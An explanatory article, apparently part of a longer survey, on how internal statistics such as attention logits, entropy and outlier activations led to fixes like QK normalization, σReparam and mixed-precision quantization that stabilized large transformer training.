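# Internal activation statistics and the fixes that made large-model training stable

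## What can go wrong in training a transformer, and what can be measured inside it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers, as are many models for images and speech. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, by making small corrections hundreds of thousands of times. The prediction error, called the loss, usually falls steadily during training, but sometimes it jumps, or begins to climb and never comes back down.

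The loss alone rarely reveals why training went wrong. Engineers therefore also record internal statistics, which are numbers that summarize a model's activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes an input), weights or gradients. They compute these statistics without interpreting what the values represent. Understanding the statistics still takes some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

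### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, which every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is a coordinate, and the value at one coordinate for one token is an activation.

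Two kinds of layer alternate. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers work on each token separately.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. To work out how much one token should draw on another, the head takes the query of the first and the key of the second and computes the attention logit:

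z = q·k / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the query and the key. The logit is large when the two vectors are long or point in similar directions. The softmax function then exponentiates each of a token's logits and divides by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

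Because the attention weights must sum to 1, a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful to it. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026), the surplus usually goes to a token with little content, typically the first, which is called an attention sink. A few activations at that token grow to hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, and these are called massive activations.

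A feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. After the last layer, a final matrix and another softmax turn the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

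Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the numbers in it can grow. Normalization rescales them. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. RMSNorm, which many recent models use, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry. Neither removes outliers. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, gives the square root of the vector's width as the limit on the size of an RMSNorm output entry before the gain. For a width of 8,192, that limit is about 90, while a typical entry is around 1.

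Placement matters too. The original transformer normalized after each addition to the residual stream. Most current models use pre-norm placement, in which a layer normalizes its own input and leaves the stream itself alone:

new stream = old stream + layer(Norm(old stream))

McClendon and colleagues point out that a very large activation can have little effect on the prediction and still change how the model learns. The next layer receives a normalized copy of the stream, so the stream's overall scale hardly affects what that layer computes. But the gradient that flows back through the normalization shrinks in proportion to 1/RMS.

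### One training step

In a training step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and a backward pass computes the gradient: for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then changes the weights. The standard choice for language models has long been Adam, usually in a version called AdamW. It keeps two running averages for every weight, m for recent gradients and s for recent squared gradients. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, the update is

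w ← w − η · ( m / (√s + ε) + λw )

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam divides each weight's step by its own √s, so a weight with small but consistent gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. The last term, λw, is weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero, so a weight keeps growing only if the gradients increase it faster than the decay shrinks it.

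Two other common precautions are warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps, and gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit. The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, with 375 billion parameters, was pre-trained for 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or about 15 trillion tokens in total. Its learning rate peaked at 0.00014.

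### Number formats

All of this arithmetic uses numbers stored in a fixed number of bits. In a floating-point format, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the range, and others hold a fraction, which sets the precision. The 32-bit format has about seven decimal digits of precision and a very wide range. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has a maximum of 65,504, while bfloat16 keeps the full 32-bit range but has only two or three digits of precision. A widely used 8-bit format goes up to 448, and a typical 4-bit format can express only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6. Smaller formats save memory and make multiplication faster, which is a strong financial reason to use them.

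A number format with too little range overflows on large values, and one with too little precision loses small changes. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 256 gives 256. Training systems often keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that in K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter predecessor of K2-Horizon, the overall size of the weights stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 0.0000015, and gives numerical precision as the suspected cause.

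Outliers increase rounding error in low-bit formats, because the values in a group usually share a scale factor that must be large enough to cover the largest of them. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activation in each of 27 open model checkpoints, with peaks ranging from the hundreds to about 700,000. In Qwen3-32B, the peak was 35,328, while the median magnitude of the activations on the same token was 12.4. An 8-bit integer format with 127 positive levels would need a spacing of about 278 to reach that peak, so most of the ordinary values on that token would round to zero.

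### Divergence, loss spikes and what they cost

Training can fail slowly or suddenly. In a slow divergence, the loss stops improving and drifts upwards for good. A loss spike is a sudden jump, and Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that the loss often recovers. Telling the two apart takes some judgment. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 consecutive steps.

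Chance plays a large part in whether a training run is stable. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model four times on data containing 15% random noise, changing only the random seed. Two runs diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one trained without trouble. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a recipe is stable. For their main comparisons, they repeated each setting with 20 seeds.

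Spikes also differ in how much harm they do. The K2-V2 team let narrow spikes pass but rolled the model back to an earlier checkpoint after wide ones, which sometimes hurt the model's later performance on tasks. In the chemistry models described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss did not recover from a spike by itself. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the batch of text that sets off a spike only delays the next failure by a small number of steps, so although the batch may be the trigger, the weakness is already in the model.

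A failed training run can waste millions of dollars. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, cite the unusually explicit figures for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train, at a rental cost of $5.576 million. If such a run failed beyond repair at the halfway point, it would waste about $2.8 million. Frontier runs cost far more. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the most expensive run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

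Most failures do not destroy a whole run. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, so going back to the latest one would lose less than 0.1% of the 375-billion-parameter model's pre-training. More work is lost when a fault began long before anyone noticed it or comes from the model's design, because an earlier checkpoint then contains the same problem. Instability also costs money outside the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

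### Attention entropy

One internal statistic needs a closer look, because it connects the size of the attention logits to the behaviour of a head. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one token with attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

The entropy of a head's attention is ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, when the weight is spread evenly over three tokens, and zero when all of it falls on one token.

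If the three logits are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83 nats. Multiplying the logits by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, keeps the tokens in the same order but gives the first one more than 99.99% of the weight and lowers the entropy to about 0.0005 nats. The head also becomes much harder to correct, because almost no gradient gets through the softmax. The derivative of the top token's weight with respect to its own logit falls from 0.22 to about 0.00005.

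In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) named a fall of this kind during training "entropy collapse" and observed it alongside instability in several types of model. To test whether one causes the other, they multiplied all of an image model's attention logits by ten partway through training, almost exactly as in the example. When they did this during warm-up, entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable, but when they did it later, the model recovered, though with lower accuracy. So a collapse can cause instability but does not always. A common remedy is QK normalization, which bounds the logits by normalizing queries and keys before their dot product.

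### What engineers log

The table lists the main internal statistics. Teams compute them for each head or layer, or for the model as a whole.

| Statistic | How to compute it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum attention logit | The largest q·k/√d in a head or layer | Heads whose softmax is close to saturating |
| Attention entropy | −Σ a ln a, averaged over tokens | Heads that focus on a single token |
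| Gradient norm | Square root of the sum of squared gradients | Sudden or vanishing learning signals |
| Parameter norm | The same sum for the weights | Slow growth or shrinkage of the weights |
| Activation norm or RMS | The overall size of a token's vector | Growth of the residual stream |
| Maximum-to-median ratio | Largest absolute entry divided by the median one | A few coordinates that stand far above the rest |
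| Kurtosis | Average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance | Rare extreme values; a bell curve scores 3 |

The maximum attention logit is probably the most direct warning sign, but it has no universal danger level. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, settings with too high a learning rate became prone to divergence once the maximum logit passed about 4,000 at step 1,000. With noisy data, the threshold was about 1,800. Wortsman and colleagues had put the threshold at 10,000, measured at step 2,000 of longer runs. The maximum is also hard to obtain, because modern training uses fused attention programs such as FlashAttention, which never write out the full table of logits. Huang and colleagues consider the extra work of recovering it unacceptable in a large run.

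Average attention entropy has the opposite weakness to a maximum, because it can hide a fault in a single head. If one head in 64 collapses and the others don't change, the average falls by less than 2%. Low entropy can also be healthy, because some heads are useful precisely when they attend to exactly one token. Router statistics can similarly miss faults in mixture-of-experts models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that experts in one such model could stop working even while these statistics looked normal.

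Gradient norms take little compute to track and nearly everyone logs them, but they may not reveal a fault that builds up slowly. In one run, Huang and colleagues deliberately damaged the precision of the attention calculation. The pattern of weight updates became abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss started rising, and the loss and gradient norm both kept falling in the meantime. Wortsman and colleagues found that very small gradients can themselves be a problem, because the updates become too small once gradients shrink to around the size of Adam's ε.

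When activations contain outliers, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. The maximum-to-median ratio rises when the largest activation grows, but also when the median falls, and McClendon and colleagues saw it rise while the largest activation was shrinking. Chen and colleagues found a model with a peak activation of 7,968 but a ratio of only about 574, because the other activations on that token were also large. The absolute peak matters for low-precision arithmetic even when the ratio is modest. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves kurtosis unchanged, so kurtosis does not measure absolute size. It also does not show which coordinate holds the extreme value.

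### The question for AI safety

Many people who work on AI safety favour research into model internals because they believe it helps safety far more than it helps capabilities (what AI systems can do). A gain in capabilities from such research is called spillover. Internal statistics are a difficult case for this belief. They are measurements of model internals, and a more stable or cheaper training run is a gain in capabilities. But an engineer can log a maximum logit without any interest in what the model has learned, and might have found the same fix by trial and error. If such measurements made large models easier to train, does that count against the belief?

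## First sightings: idle attention heads and outlier dimensions, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2021, language researchers found two odd patterns inside transformers. Many attention heads put most of their weight on tokens with almost no content, and a few coordinates of the residual stream held values far larger than the rest. The researchers wanted to know what the models had learned about grammar and word meaning, and did not connect either pattern with failed training runs.

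Most of the early studies were of BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and its base version has about 110 million parameters, with 12 attention heads in each of 12 layers. Its input begins with a classification token, and a separator token marks the end of each passage.

### Attention to tokens without content

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through BERT-base and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. Most segments were 128 tokens long and contained two separators. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention weight, whereas evenly spread attention would give them 2/128, or about 1.6%.

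Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. A head acting as a no-op on a given input adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Heads with a recognizable job suggested this explanation. In one head in layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, and the head picks the right verb 87% of the time. Words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator instead. The separator probably doesn't collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because it would have to attend to the rest of the text, and separators gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

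To test whether attention to the separator token was a no-op, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each attention weight, which shows how much BERT's predictions would change if a head attended slightly more or less to a token. For the separator, these gradients became very small from layer 5 onwards, the same point at which attention to it became high. That fits the no-op reading, although a gradient only measures the effect of a small change. Clark and colleagues also reported the average attention entropy of every head, four years before Zhai and colleagues used the same statistic to study unstable training.

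Other groups soon saw the same thing. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that in 30% of about 400 hand-sorted attention maps, attention went mainly to the classification and separator tokens. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that predicts the next token. Across 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, 57% of all attention went to the first token, and in some heads the figure was over 97%. Because a token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, evenly spread attention would give the first token about 14% in a sentence of 28 tokens, roughly the average length. Vig and Belinkov called this pattern "null attention" (now called an attention sink) and excluded it from the rest of their analysis as uninformative.

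An attention weight is only half of what determines a token's influence, because the head multiplies it by a vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of a head as

output = Σ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight on token j and f(xⱼ) is that token's value vector after a further matrix has mapped it back to the width of the residual stream. They measured each token's contribution as the length of αⱼf(xⱼ). A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2.

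When Kobayashi and colleagues applied this measure to the data from Clark and colleagues, they found that separators, classification tokens, periods and commas still had large weights but generally made small contributions. For separators, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was higher. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. The short vectors also help explain the small gradients, because changing αⱼ changes the head's output in proportion to f(xⱼ).

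*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) challenged the view that these heads were idle. It traced each head's output back to the original input tokens and concluded that separators store general context, which other heads then read. Both findings could be true, because a vector with a small norm can contain traces of the whole passage and still add little to the residual stream. But a large attention weight on the separator does not by itself prove that a head is doing nothing.

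### Coordinates that dominate the rest

The second pattern was the outlier dimension, a fixed coordinate of the residual stream whose values are far larger in magnitude than the others across many tokens. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) examined 3.7 million token vectors from BERT-base. Coordinate 557 had the lowest of the 768 values in 96.6% of them. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, had two such coordinates.

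Luo and colleagues attributed the outliers to positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text. They trained RoBERTa with and without these embeddings and found outliers only in the model that had them. But the model without them could not use word order, and its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 354, against 4.3 for the normal model. A model that predicts so badly may lack outliers for other reasons.

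In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues independently found outliers and tested how much the model depends on them. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, and they looked for coordinates where its gain and offset were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. They found two in BERT-base, coordinates 308 and 381. Setting both coordinates' gains and offsets to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 parameters.

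Removing the outliers raised BERT's loss from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability it assigned to the right word fell from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 93. Zeroing 48 parameters at random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31. Removing the outliers from RoBERTa raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the intact RoBERTa correctly predicted "action" between "comedy" and "horror", but it predicted "dinner" after the outliers were removed.

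The effect of removing BERT's outliers depended on when they were removed. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both outlier coordinates after fine-tuning BERT on a specific language task, its score fell by as much as 44 points. Scores fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points if the coordinates were removed before fine-tuning. BERT evidently relies on its outliers, but it can learn these tasks nearly as well without them.

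Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT from scratch to see when outliers appear. The unusual gains and offsets began to separate from the others after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall. They did not know whether the outliers caused the drop in loss or the reverse, but they suggested that building outliers into a model from the start might make it learn faster. Most later engineering tried to get rid of outliers instead.

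For Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, outliers were a measurement problem. Researchers often judge how similar two words are inside a model from the cosine similarity of their vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each coordinate adds one term to the sum, so its contribution is easy to calculate. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in each of four models. In the later layers, one to five coordinates dominated the result. In two layers of XLNet, another model of BERT's generation, a single coordinate contributed over 99% of the average similarity. The largest coordinate in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 coordinates add up to only about 460, so almost any two words will look alike on this measure.

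Leaving out one coordinate in layer 11 of BERT changed the similarities so much that the new ones explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. Timkey and van Schijndel recommended rescaling every coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which brought the similarities closer to human judgments in nearly all layers. They also hoped for models that would not develop coordinates with such a large effect, since those models would be easier to interpret.

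Timkey and van Schijndel found that zeroing the coordinates that dominate similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions. This seems to contradict *BERT Busters*, in which Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in every layer at once. But Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in single layers near the end of the model, and Kovaleva and colleagues also found that disabling a coordinate in the last layer alone did little harm. Outlier dimensions probably matter mostly for what happens in earlier layers.

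Kovaleva and colleagues found the outlier at different coordinates in two published copies of BERT-base, so its position seems to be an accident of training. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic studied the harder question of why outliers fall on single coordinates.

### Compression engineers meet the outliers

Early findings suggested that the two patterns were related. Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that outlier dimensions respond strongly to periods and to the first token, both common targets of idle heads. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) reports that outlier size correlates with attention to special tokens and with how often a token occurs in the training data. The clearest early evidence of a link came from engineers who wanted to make BERT smaller.

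In 2021, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort at the chip company Qualcomm published *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. When they converted BERT's weights and activations to 8-bit integers, its average score on a set of language tests fell from 83.1 to 71.0. With 8-bit weights and full-precision activations, the score was 83.2, so quantizing the activations caused the drop. They then exempted one group of activations at a time from quantization and traced most of the damage to the residual stream just after the feed-forward layers, where a few coordinates held very large values, often at separator tokens.

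Bondarenko and colleagues followed these values into the next attention layer and found that they produced large query-key products, which sent most tokens' attention to the separator. Citing Clark and colleagues, they suggested that the outliers help heads perform a no-op. They had found the outliers by looking for the source of rounding errors, an engineering problem, and then used interpretability research to explain them. Their paper does not cite Luo or Kovaleva.

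The 2021 paper had already linked the outliers to attention heads. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) credits it with identifying the outliers but attributes the link to a 2023 paper, *Quantizable Transformers*, which went further by changing attention itself.

Larger models made the problem worse. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, wanted to run models with up to 175 billion parameters in half the usual memory. The most common 8-bit method maps each value x to a whole number between −127 and 127:

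q = round(127 · x / largest absolute value)

Multiplying q by the largest absolute value and dividing by 127 recovers an approximation of x. Ordinary activations in their models usually lay between −3.5 and 3.5, which gives steps of about 0.028. In the 13-billion-parameter model, typical outliers were close to 60 in size. A single value of 60 in the group widens the steps to 60/127, or about 0.47, so everything between −0.23 and 0.23 rounds to zero.

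| Original value | After rounding, if the largest value is 3.5 | After rounding, if the largest value is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.11 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| 2.1 | 2.09 | 1.89 |

Giving each token its own scale helps little, because the same coordinates carry outliers at most tokens.

Dettmers and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of 6 in at least 25% of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. They chose 6 because handling every coordinate with values that large separately almost eliminated the loss of accuracy from rounding.

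By this definition, outliers became systematic at about 6.7 billion parameters. In a model of that size, they appeared in every layer and at 75% of token positions, compared with 62% of layers and 28% of positions in a model with 6 billion parameters. A 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values in the larger model, all in six coordinates. The jump is less sudden than these figures suggest, because they compare EleutherAI's GPT-J with a larger model from Meta. Among Meta's models, the change occurred somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Dettmers and colleagues also found that outliers increased smoothly as perplexity improved, which suggests that size is only part of the cause.

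The outliers were as important in these models as in BERT. Setting at most seven outlier coordinates to zero increased perplexity by 600% to 1,000% and cut the average weight on a head's most-attended token from about 40% to about 20%. Setting seven random coordinates to zero increased perplexity by about 0.1%.

Since the outliers could be neither rounded nor removed, Dettmers and colleagues kept them in higher precision. A matrix multiplication is a sum over coordinates, so it can be split into two parts. Their method multiplies the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits, then adds the results. For the 13-billion-parameter model, ordinary 8-bit rounding had raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than a model half its size. The mixed method brought it back to 12.45. It also cut the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters,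 almost in half, so it fitted on a server with eight consumer graphics cards. The method was slower, especially in small models, where the extra steps took more time than the 8-bit arithmetic saved.

Six of these teams set out to interpret models: Clark and colleagues, Vig and Belinkov, Kobayashi and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues, and Timkey and van Schijndel. Kovaleva's group used pruning, a compression technique that sets weights to zero, to analyze models. Bondarenko and colleagues and Dettmers and colleagues set out to compress models, though Dettmers was also interested in interpreting them. In the blog post *llm int8 and emergent features*, Dettmers (2022) recalls trying out two pitches for the paper at a conference, one about making large models accessible and one about how outliers change what transformers learn. The post is mostly about the second.

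In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers and colleagues also suggested that outliers might make 16-bit training unstable in models above 6.7 billion parameters, because multiplying such large values can exceed the format's maximum. Adding up 19 products of 60 × 60 would exceed it, but their 13-billion-parameter model had only seven outlier dimensions. They did not test the idea, and in the blog post from the same month Dettmers listed more stable training among the effects of outliers.

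## Attention logit growth, entropy collapse and QK normalization, 2020 to 2025

Dettmers and colleagues had only suggested that outliers might destabilize training. In the best-known case where engineers traced a large model's failure to an internal statistic and fixed it, the attention logits had grown too large. The fix was QK normalization, which a small team had published in 2020 to improve translation, more than two years before Google researchers reported uncontrolled logit growth in a large vision model.

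### A method for translating with little data

Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, wanted better translations for language pairs with little training text. For Galician and English, they had only 10,000 examples. They started from *Transformers without Tears* (2019), in which Nguyen and Salazar had improved translation for the same five language pairs by changing how and where a transformer normalizes its vectors. One of those changes rescaled each token's whole vector before the attention layer split it into heads. Henry and colleagues instead rescaled the queries and keys inside each head:

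z = g · (q/‖q‖) · (k/‖k‖)

Without g, the formula gives the cosine similarity of q and k, which lies between −1 and 1 regardless of the vectors' lengths. That range is too narrow for a softmax. A token with a logit of 1 gets only about seven times the weight of a token with a logit of −1, so dozens of irrelevant tokens would together outweigh a relevant one. The formula therefore multiplies the cosine similarity by a learned number g, whereas standard attention divides the dot product by √d. Henry and colleagues initialized g to log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sentence length in the training data. For L = 72, this is about 12.3.

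Henry and colleagues bounded the logits because the softmax responds only to differences between them. Logits of 760, 752 and 750 give the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, with 99.96% on the first token, even though 752 is only about 1% smaller than 760. They conjectured that unbounded dot products saturate the softmax and limit the patterns that heads can learn. They illustrated this with attention maps of four heads from a small German-to-English model. Attention was concentrated on a few words without the normalization and more spread out with it, though they admitted that the comparison was not systematic.

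On the five language pairs, the new model gained an average of 0.928 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. QK normalization may not account for all of the gain, because the new model also used LayerNorm in place of Nguyen and Salazar's rescaling. The models had at most 49 million parameters, and the aim was better translation rather than stable training. Henry and colleagues looked at attention maps, but the idea for QK normalization came from earlier work on normalization. They mentioned the BERT study by Clark and colleagues only as a source of methods for future work on what normalized heads learn.

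### Two failures in vision models

Liu, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia ran into instability while enlarging Swin, an image model that computes attention within small windows (*Swin Transformer V2*, 2021). They plotted activation size by layer and found that, in a large version, the layers with the largest and smallest activations differed by a factor of 10,000. A version with 658 million parameters crashed before training finished. They attributed the gap to pre-norm placement, in which each layer adds an unnormalized output to the residual stream. They moved the normalization to the end of each layer, so that it rescales the output before the addition.

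Liu and colleagues changed the attention formula for a different reason. In large models, a few pairs of pixels dominated the attention maps of some heads, especially after they moved the normalization. They replaced the dot product with the cosine of q and k, divided by a learned number τ. Apart from an extra term for relative position, this is the formula from the translation paper with g = 1/τ. They kept τ above 0.01, so the cosine term could not exceed 100. With both changes, they trained a model with 3 billion parameters.

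QK normalization became well known because of a training failure at Google, described in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023). The team was enlarging the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. The largest earlier ViT without mixture-of-experts layers had 4 billion parameters. With the standard design and a learning rate of 0.001, the loss fell at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the attention logits grew to more than 50,000 and the attention weights became almost one-hot, with nearly all the weight on one token.

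Dehghani and colleagues applied LayerNorm to the queries and keys before the dot product, and the same 8-billion-parameter model trained without diverging. They left out LayerNorm's centring step, which makes it equivalent to RMSNorm. A vector of d entries with an RMS of 1 has length √d, so before any learned gain the normalized logit obeys

|z| = |q·k| / √d ≤ (√d · √d) / √d = √d

Each query and key in the 22-billion-parameter ViT-22B has 128 entries per head, which limits the logits to between about −11.3 and 11.3. A head can still concentrate on one token, because a gap of 22.6 between two logits makes one attention weight billions of times larger than the other. The lengths of the raw query and key vectors no longer affect the logits, so doubling every weight in the query matrix leaves them unchanged.

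Google had earlier avoided the instability by lowering the learning rate as models grew, from 0.001 to 0.0004. With QK normalization, training remained stable at 0.001. In smaller models, where lowering the learning rate still worked, Dehghani and colleagues found that QK normalization gave better results. Its advantage increased with model size, probably because the learning rate could stay high.

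Dehghani and colleagues credited the method to an unpublished investigation by Justin Gilmer and others, which Wortsman and colleagues still listed as "to appear" later in 2023. Gilmer co-authored both papers, so the method's origin at Google is clear, but the measurements that first suggested it were not public. Wortsman and colleagues do not cite the 2020 translation paper, and Gilmer's group may well have reached the same idea independently.

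### Entropy collapse and σReparam

About a month after the ViT-22B paper, Zhai and colleagues at Apple described a similar failure in terms of attention entropy. Their abstract refers to the entropy of each head, but they first monitored the average entropy over heads, tokens and examples. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image classifier, this average fell to near zero and training diverged. They cite neither the translation paper nor the study in which Clark and colleagues had reported the entropy of BERT's heads.

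Their experiment with logits multiplied by ten also showed why the timing mattered. They trained a vision transformer for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and made the change at either epoch 10 (during warm-up) or epoch 50. After each epoch, they measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. When sharpness is too high for the learning rate η, each step overshoots by more than the last. For Adam with common settings, the threshold is about 38/η, or 38,000 at a learning rate of 0.001. Only the change at epoch 10 pushed sharpness over the threshold.

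Zhai and colleagues also varied how much they scaled the logits at epoch 10. Multiplying them by more than about 6.7 caused a collapse, while factors below about 6.2 caused only a temporary fall in entropy. Dividing the logits by 100 reduced accuracy but did not destabilize training, so the sudden change alone did not cause the instability.

They then proved a lower bound on entropy. The bound uses the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Let σ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrices multiplied by a similar measure of the input's size. For a sequence of T tokens,

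H ≥ ln(1 + (T−1)β) + σ√(T(T−1)) β / (1 + (T−1)β), where β = exp(−σ√(T/(T−1)))

The minimum occurs when one logit stands above all the others, which are equal. For T = 1,024, the formula gives these values:

| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Weight on the top token in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 6.43 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 99.9998% |

The bound limits how far entropy can fall but does not predict that it will fall that far. It does help explain why a collapse can be abrupt. Because σ contains the product of two weight matrices, doubling both quadruples it. That is enough to take σ from 5, where attention must stay spread out, to 20, where it can collapse completely.

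The remedy from Apple, σReparam, controls the spectral norm directly. It replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γW / σ(W)

Here σ(W) is the spectral norm of W, and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. Computing σ(W) exactly at every step would be slow, so the method keeps a running estimate and refines it with two matrix-vector products per step. Zhai and colleagues argued that Adam's updates to a matrix of width w have a spectral norm that grows with √w, so the norms of wide matrices can rise quickly. With σReparam, the matrix's spectral norm depends only on γ, which changes at a rate unrelated to width. With γ fixed at 1, an image classifier reached only 69.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for σReparam with a learned γ and 81.8% for a standard recipe.

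The clearest evidence for σReparam comes from an image model that Zhai and colleagues trained in eight configurations, covering two learning rates and two batch sizes, with and without warm-up. Seven of the eight diverged with the original design. With σReparam, all eight converged, at an average accuracy of 81.4%, even though they had also removed the LayerNorm before each layer. In translation models with 100 encoder and 100 decoder layers, two of three runs with an existing stabilization method diverged, and none did after they added σReparam. However, the runs with σReparam averaged 28.0 BLEU, against 29.2 for the one run that did not diverge without it.

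### Why the logits grow

Zhai and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability. Their intervention shows that a forced collapse can cause it, but in an ordinary run something must first make the logits grow. Wortsman and colleagues tested whether the softmax causes this growth by replacing it with a function that turns each logit into a weight separately, without making the weights sum to 1. The logits still grew. Logit growth therefore does not require a saturated softmax. Low entropy may be mainly a symptom of that growth, though it can do further damage.

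They also found that queries and keys grew longer without becoming more closely aligned. In a pre-norm transformer, the input to the attention layer has a roughly fixed size, so the lengths of q and k depend on the weights. Tripling every weight triples the output of an ordinary matrix multiplication, but it makes the attention logit nine times larger because the logit is a product of two such outputs. Wortsman and colleagues suggested that this quadratic dependence is why attention logits become too large before other quantities do, but they did not test this directly.

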